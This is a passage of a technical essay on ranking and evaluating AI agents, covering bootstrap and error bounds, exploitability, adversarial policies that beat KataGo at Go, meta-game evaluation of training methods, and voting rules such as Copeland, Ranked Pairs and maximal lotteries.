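Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow when a sample misses rare results. An agent with an 80% chance of winning each game will win ten out of ten about 11% of the time. Every resample of those ten games is also ten wins, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

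Game Arena's softening of noisy win rates, described earlier, doesn't prevent sudden changes in the weights. It shrinks a difference but never changes its sign, so A and B would still swap places at $e=0$.

### What an error bound guarantees

Statistical theory offers a firmer guarantee than the bootstrap, but one that is harder to obtain. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* proves that if every estimated payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, no player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ in the true game by deviating from an equilibrium of the estimated game. The bound is $2\epsilon$ because the estimate may overstate the payoff of the current strategy by up to $\epsilon$ and understate the payoff of the alternative by up to $\epsilon$. By the same argument, every true equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the estimated game to within $2\epsilon$.

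The errors have to be small in every cell at once, which is harder than being right about any one cell. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality with a correction for making $K$ estimates together, requires

$$n=\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

games per cell to keep the chance of any larger error below $\delta$. Eight models in a two-player game have 28 pairings. For errors of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 1,400 games per pairing, or 39,000 in total. For errors of at most 1 point, it needs about 35,000 per pairing, or almost a million in total. These figures are pessimistic, and in the paper's experiments the algorithms were accurate more often than the theory predicts.

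Even a million games would not determine which agent gets the weight. If A leads B by 0.01, a player who wrongly puts all the weight on B lowers their payoff by only 0.01, which is well within the guarantee.

*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) shows that if a property of the game changes by at most $\lambda$ times any change in the payoffs, then payoffs accurate to $\epsilon/\lambda$ give the property to within $\epsilon$. An agent's average payoff against a fixed mix of opponents is such a property, with $\lambda=1$, but equilibrium weights are not, since a small change in payoffs can move them from 0 to 1. An evaluator could therefore solve for a mix once, publish it, and score later agents against it.

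Another remedy is to accept an approximate equilibrium. If the payoffs are accurate to 0.01, a reasonable candidate is any equilibrium in which no player can gain more than 0.02 by switching strategy, and the evaluator can choose the one with the highest entropy. A and B then share the weight equally if A's measured lead is at most 0.04, and the weight shifts gradually towards A as the lead grows beyond that. The result is steadier, but it ignores small differences, some of which are real.

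### Opponents outside the table

Collecting more samples doesn't show how an agent would do against an opponent missing from the table. If a table contains only rock and scissors, rock gets all the weight and has zero regret, even though paper would beat it every time.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, where the value is 0, the exploitability of an agent $\pi$ is the most that any opponent $b$ could win against it:

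$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\text{all } b} G(b,\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{b\text{ in the table}} G(b,\pi)$$

Adding opponents to the table can raise the right-hand side but never lower it, so a score based on the table is a lower bound on exploitability. If this bound is high, the agent has a weakness, but if it is low, the table may just lack the opponent that would expose one.

For a simple agent, an evaluator can compute the best response exactly. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* does this for its trained pricing policies, which react only to the last pair of prices. For larger games, evaluators usually freeze the agent and train a new one to beat it. Any success raises the lower bound on the agent's exploitability, but a failure may only mean that the training was too short or explored the wrong strategies.

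Policy-space response oracles, a method that grew out of an older one called double oracle, build the table through repeated searches of this kind:

1. Start with a few strategies and fill in their payoffs.
2. Find an equilibrium of the table.
3. Search for a best response to that equilibrium among all possible strategies.
4. Add the response to the table, and repeat until no response gains anything.

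If we start with rock alone, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of the new table is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against that mix, so the search stops at an equilibrium of the full game. That conclusion depends on the third step finding a true best response.

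In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models. Many times over, they drew an opponent's move from the current equilibrium, told Llama 2 to expect it, and asked for a reply. They then added the most common reply to the table. The family of methods they tested, which includes this one, produced strategies that were harder to exploit than those the model gave when prompted directly. But the most common reply may not be the best one. If the model can't produce a counter-strategy, the search will miss it, and the final mix will look safer than it is.

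### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The best-known example of a missing opponent comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could also run KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves.

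Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, but it worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked that method and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

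In a table of ordinary Go players, KataGo would get all the equilibrium weight and have no regret. If we add the adversary to a table with KataGo and one amateur, the three form a cycle. Nash averaging then gives all three a score of 0, whatever the exact win rates, so the amateur ties with KataGo for first place. This ranking makes sense for someone who expects to face that adversary often, but it would be absurd as advice on which player to learn Go from. Finding a missing opponent improves the estimate of exploitability but can make the equilibrium ranking less useful for ordinary purposes.

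The weakness was also hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practising the known trick.** KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. A new one then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
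- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a fresh adversary beat it in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
- **A different kind of neural network.** They trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual design. The ring attack beat it too.

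The nine-round experiment shows most clearly how a table of scores can mislead when an opponent is missing. The final defender looked almost safe against the earlier attackers, but the missing opponent used a variation on a trick that the defender had trained against for nine rounds.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest reporting a more useful number, the computing power needed to train an opponent that wins. Evaluators can measure this without finding the best possible opponent, and can compare it across agents provided the attackers use similar methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be unusually vulnerable, and their adversaries could query the network without limit. A program would be harder to attack if the attacker could not run its network. However, the expert who won by hand had no such access during those games.

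### When the strategy is a training method

Developers often want to compare training methods, not finished agents, and this adds another source of noise. The same method can produce very different agents from different random seeds. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat each training method as a strategy in the meta-game and proceed as follows:

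1. Train several agents with each method, using different seeds.
2. For each method, draw the same number of its agents at random, with replacement, and treat the method as an equal mixture of them.
3. Build the payoff table from matches among these mixtures. If the seats differ, assign them at random.
4. Find the equilibrium with the highest entropy and calculate each method's regret against it, along with any other statistics of interest.
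5. Draw new sets of agents and repeat, which gives a range for every statistic.

Since the procedure reuses stored match results, repeating it requires little extra play and no new training. It includes matches between agents trained by the same method with different seeds, so it can detect incompatible conventions like those seen earlier in Hanabi.

This bootstrap measures variation between training runs, which resampling games cannot. Suppose half of a method's training runs produce an agent that scores 8 and the other half produce one that scores 2. An evaluator who trained four agents could use a million games to measure almost exactly how good those four are. But one time in eight, all four would be of the same kind, and the method would appear to average 8 or 2 instead of 5. Only more training runs can reduce that risk, and for large models they take far more compute than games.

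Li and Wellman applied the framework to negotiation games and found that letting agents search ahead during play generally improved their results. They recommend measuring regret against something other than an equilibrium when evaluators have reason to expect opponents with particular flaws. This is a sensible answer to the Go problem if the evaluator knows who those opponents will be.

### Agents that change

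A payoff table assumes that each agent stays the same, but language models often don't. Even when the model is fixed, the software that shows it the game and reads its moves can change. Plomecka and colleagues re-entered eight models after updating this software, and Claude Opus 4.6's rating rose from 46 to 147. New opponents joined at the same time, but the ratings of the 15 unchanged entries moved by at most 27 points. The evaluator therefore has to treat a model with new software as a new strategy and replay its matches, as Plomecka and colleagues did.

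Agents can also adapt during a match. Game Arena's poker models, for example, can study earlier hands. A payoff table can include such an agent if its strategy is defined as its entire learning rule and it starts each match with no memory of previous ones, as with the pricing agents described above.

An agent's result can depend on the length of the match. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per round for the first 100 rounds while it studies its opponent, and gains 1 point per round after that. It loses 100 points in a 100-round match and gains 800 in a 1,000-round match. The two lengths need separate tables, and neither table shows which agent would win a 300-round match.

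An agent that remembers earlier matches is harder still to include, because its payoff depends on whom it has already met and in what order, while each cell of the payoff table holds only one average. Switching off the learning, as Jordan and colleagues did for TacTex, leaves one of the agent's abilities out of the score. An evaluator could instead enter the same agent several times, say with no experience, after 10 matches and after 100. This would show how much the agent gains from experience, but each extra entry would need its own matches against every other agent, and the agent would have to stop learning while it played them.

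## When is voting a better way to combine results than an equilibrium?

Voting is the better method when scores on different tasks have no common scale and the evaluator has already chosen a mix of tasks that reflects what matters. Lanctot and colleagues argued for this approach in 2023. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines these rankings into one. Each task has one vote unless the evaluator gives it more.

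### Five ballots

Their running example is a pentathlon with three agents and five events:

| Number of events | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 1 | B | C | A |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events, and ahead of B in three. That makes C the Condorcet winner, an agent that beats every other agent head to head. A beats B by four events to one. Three of the rules that Lanctot and colleagues tested always pick a Condorcet winner if there is one:

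- **Copeland**, the earlier count of rivals beaten, gives C two, A one and B none.
- **Ranked Pairs**, which again works down from the widest margin, accepts A over B, then C over A and C over B, so the order is C, A, B.
- **Maximal lotteries** turns the margins into a zero-sum game. Two players each pick an agent, and the payoff is the number of events in which a player's agent finishes ahead, minus the number in which it finishes behind. C has a positive payoff against both rivals, so the equilibrium gives it all the weight.

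Borda's rule, which awards 2 points for first place and 1 for second, ties A and C at 6 points each. Elo ties them too, because each wins 6 of its 10 comparisons.

The rules give different answers when there is a cycle. Suppose B and C swap places in the event that ended A, C, B. A still beats B by four to one, but now B beats C and C beats A, each by three to two. Copeland ties all three. Ranked Pairs accepts A over B and then needs a tie-break, which puts either A or C first. Maximal lotteries gives C a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. C gets the highest probability because only B beats it, and B loses heavily to A.

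To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues repeatedly remove the agents that have weight in the equilibrium and solve the game again. In AgentBench, one language model beat all the others remaining in each of the first six rounds. In the seventh round, ChatGLM and text-bison-001 shared almost all the weight.

### What voting gains

Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks. On raw Atari scores, the task chooser would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000. Rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 avoids this, but the scale then depends on the best and worst agents in the table. Voting only compares agents within each task, so it needs no rescaling.

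Voting rules also have guarantees that mathematicians have studied for decades:

| | Picks a Condorcet winner | Resists copies of agents | Keeps a winner when task sets merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The property in the last column is that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set. No deterministic rule can guarantee this and also always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. The maximal lotteries rule can do both because its result may be a lottery over agents. The property in the first column rules out the earlier case, in which Nash averaging placed last a prompt that beat every other prompt head to head.

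All nine voting rules tested on the Atari scores of eight agents ranked Rainbow first, whereas Nash averaging tied it with three others. Adding a human and a random player barely changed the order of the original eight, but the human's rank depended heavily on the rule. Counting first places ranked the human first, with the top score in 19 games to Rainbow's 11, while Borda ranked the human sixth and Copeland seventh. Evaluators who use voting therefore still have to decide how much a few outstanding results should count.

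### What rankings leave out

A ballot records who came first but not by how much. As Lanctot and colleagues explain, Nash averaging ranks one expected win of 10 points above seven wins of 1 point, while maximal lotteries uses only the number of wins. If the points are money, the size of a win matters. Ballots can also turn noise into votes, because a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

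The objection that Nash averaging discards most of the tasks can also apply to majority voting rules. If more than half of the tasks rank the agents in the same order, Copeland and Ranked Pairs return that order regardless of the other tasks. In the earlier score table, coding ranks the agents X, Z, Y and negotiation ranks them Y, Z, X. With three coding tasks and one negotiation task, the result is X, Z, Y whatever the negotiation scores are. The objection did not apply to the Atari data, where all 54 games ranked the eight agents differently.

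Kenneth Arrow proved a deeper limit of voting in 1950. With three or more candidates, no rule that turns every possible set of rankings into a single ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on how voters rank a third. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in a benchmark of 23 language models on 57 exam subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and length of answer as the voters.

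A search through sets of three measures turned up majority cycles in 51 subjects. Under Borda, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already listed, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for ordinary task suites, because accuracy often trades off against speed, whereas a strong model tends to do well on many tasks. Gordienko and colleagues also give conditions under which majority voting produces no cycles. One is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. All 57 subjects met this condition in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested. An evaluator can check for it before relying on a vote.

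### Voting with most of the ballots missing

Many voting rules assume that every voter ranks every candidate, but most agents in a large tournament never meet. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give each agent a rating $\theta$ and choose the ratings that disagree least with the available ballots. If $N(a,b)$ ballots rank $a$ above $b$, the total disagreement is

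$$L(\theta)=\sum_{a\neq b} N(a,b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}$$

Each ballot that ranks $a$ above $b$ adds a penalty, which is almost 0 if $a$ has a much higher rating and almost 1 if $b$ does. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the penalty changes between these values. The ratings that minimize the total penalty always put a Condorcet winner first, but Elo ratings may not. Suppose two ballots rank A first, B second and C third, and three rank C first, A second and B third. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals by three to two, but Elo puts A first because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins six. Elo's ranking isn't clearly wrong, since A never finishes last and C finishes last on two ballots.

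In simulated tournaments of 20 agents, the method came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. The researchers also tested it on 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game, with 52,958 human players, too many to fill a full payoff table. On held-out games, the ratings misordered about 8.1 of the 21 pairs in each game, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. The gain is small, and 8.1 is the lowest error reached before further training made the predictions worse. The method is also not guaranteed to find the best ratings, because the function it minimizes can have several local minima.

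### Should a repeated task count more than once?

The main disagreement is about how to count tasks that test the same thing. Liu and colleagues treat repeated prompts as redundancy that a rating should ignore. Lanctot and colleagues reject this because an evaluator who can't give a task more weight by repeating it has no way to show that the task is important.

The guarantee against copies listed in the table of voting rules covers only agents, which are the candidates. Tasks are the voters, so copying a task adds a voter and can change the result. In the pentathlon, two more copies of the event in which A came first, B second and C third would let A beat C by four events to three and become the Condorcet winner. That is the right result if the event matters three times as much as each of the others, but someone could also exploit the rule by adding copies just to help A.

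The results alone don't show which of these is true. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, proposes a compromise in which similar tasks share weight, and a small change to a task changes the weights only slightly. An evaluator could then deliberately raise the weight of important tasks. But someone still has to define similarity, because one buyer may see coding tests in two programming languages as near-copies while another sees them as testing separate skills.

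For a fixed deployment, repeated tasks should count if they come from a record of the actual work, as with the earlier company that has three coding jobs for every negotiation. If the scores share a useful unit, such as money saved, an average is better than a vote because it keeps the size of the differences between agents. Voting makes more sense when the tasks are scored in different units, such as speed, accuracy and customer ratings.

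Anyone can add prompts to an open leaderboard, so it matters more that duplicate prompts don't change the ranking. An equilibrium can ensure this, and so can removing duplicates before a vote. But removing every duplicate would also discard information about demand, because it would hide how many people asked the same question. Counting each prompt once per user would preserve much of that information and stop one person from adding weight to a prompt by resubmitting it, although fake accounts could get around the limit.

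Neither popularity nor a majority should decide a safety test. Suppose model P complies with 1% of dangerous requests on nine tests and 60% on a tenth, while model Q complies with 2% on all ten. P wins the vote nine to one, but Q is much safer. If an adversary chose the tasks, Q would rank first because its worst result is 2%, compared with 60% for P. But a ranking puts some model first even when every model is dangerous, so the evaluator should also set a maximum failure rate for each hazard and report each model's worst result.

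### Where voting and equilibria meet

Maximal lotteries is both a voting method and an equilibrium method, since its result is a Nash equilibrium that linear programming can find. It differs from Nash averaging in that its payoffs count tasks won instead of adding up scores, and it rates agents by their probability at the equilibrium (a mass rating). Repeated tasks still affect it because they change the margins used as payoffs.

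Evaluators can also use the two approaches in sequence. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write search algorithms for playing games and compared them with 15 established ones. They ranked the algorithms within each game using α-Rank, the evolutionary method described earlier, then treated each game's ranking as a ballot and combined the ballots with Soft Condorcet Optimization. On 50 games used in development, the new algorithms had an average rating of 509, compared with 504 for a standard method called PUCT, and ranked above it in 65% of games.

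Repetition affects voting too. Of the 446 games, 360 were synthetic, so a single vote over all of them would have depended mostly on the synthetic games. Li and colleagues instead reported results for four groups of games separately. On the 17 games in which the algorithms used neural networks, the new algorithms had no clear advantage over PUCT, ranking above it only 53% of the time.

*Nash without Numbers* defines an equilibrium from rankings alone. For each choice the opponent could make, a player ranks its own strategies. Each ranking becomes a ballot, weighted by the probability that the opponent makes that choice, and the winner of the vote is the best response. At an equilibrium, every player uses only strategies that win its vote.

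Take the earlier opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The ballots are:

| Opponent's move | Weight | Player's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | Paper, rock, scissors |
| Paper | 1/4 | Scissors, paper, rock |
| Scissors | 1/4 | Rock, scissors, paper |

Under Borda, paper gets 1.25 points on average, rock 1 and scissors 0.75, so paper is the best response, as it was with numerical payoffs.

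Letting a task chooser set the ballot weights separates two choices that the debate over voting and Nash averaging tends to combine: whether to use scores or rankings, and whether repeating a task gives it more weight. Listing a task three times then doesn't automatically give it three votes. The voting rule still matters, because Borda is sensitive to copied strategies.

The paper applies the idea to the same eight Atari agents, giving each agent one of four grades on each game according to its quartile. Rainbow came out strongest even when an adversary chose the games. The earlier votes had shown this only for equally weighted games. The grades probably help a consistent agent like Rainbow, because a specialist that leads one game by a huge margin gets the same grade as an agent that barely reaches the top quarter.

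Without scores, the shortcut that makes zero-sum games easy to solve no longer applies in general, even when the players' preferences are directly opposed. Coarse correlated equilibria also have no direct equivalent, because a player would have to compare gains against one opponent with losses against another. Deviation ratings depend on those comparisons, so they still need numerical payoffs.
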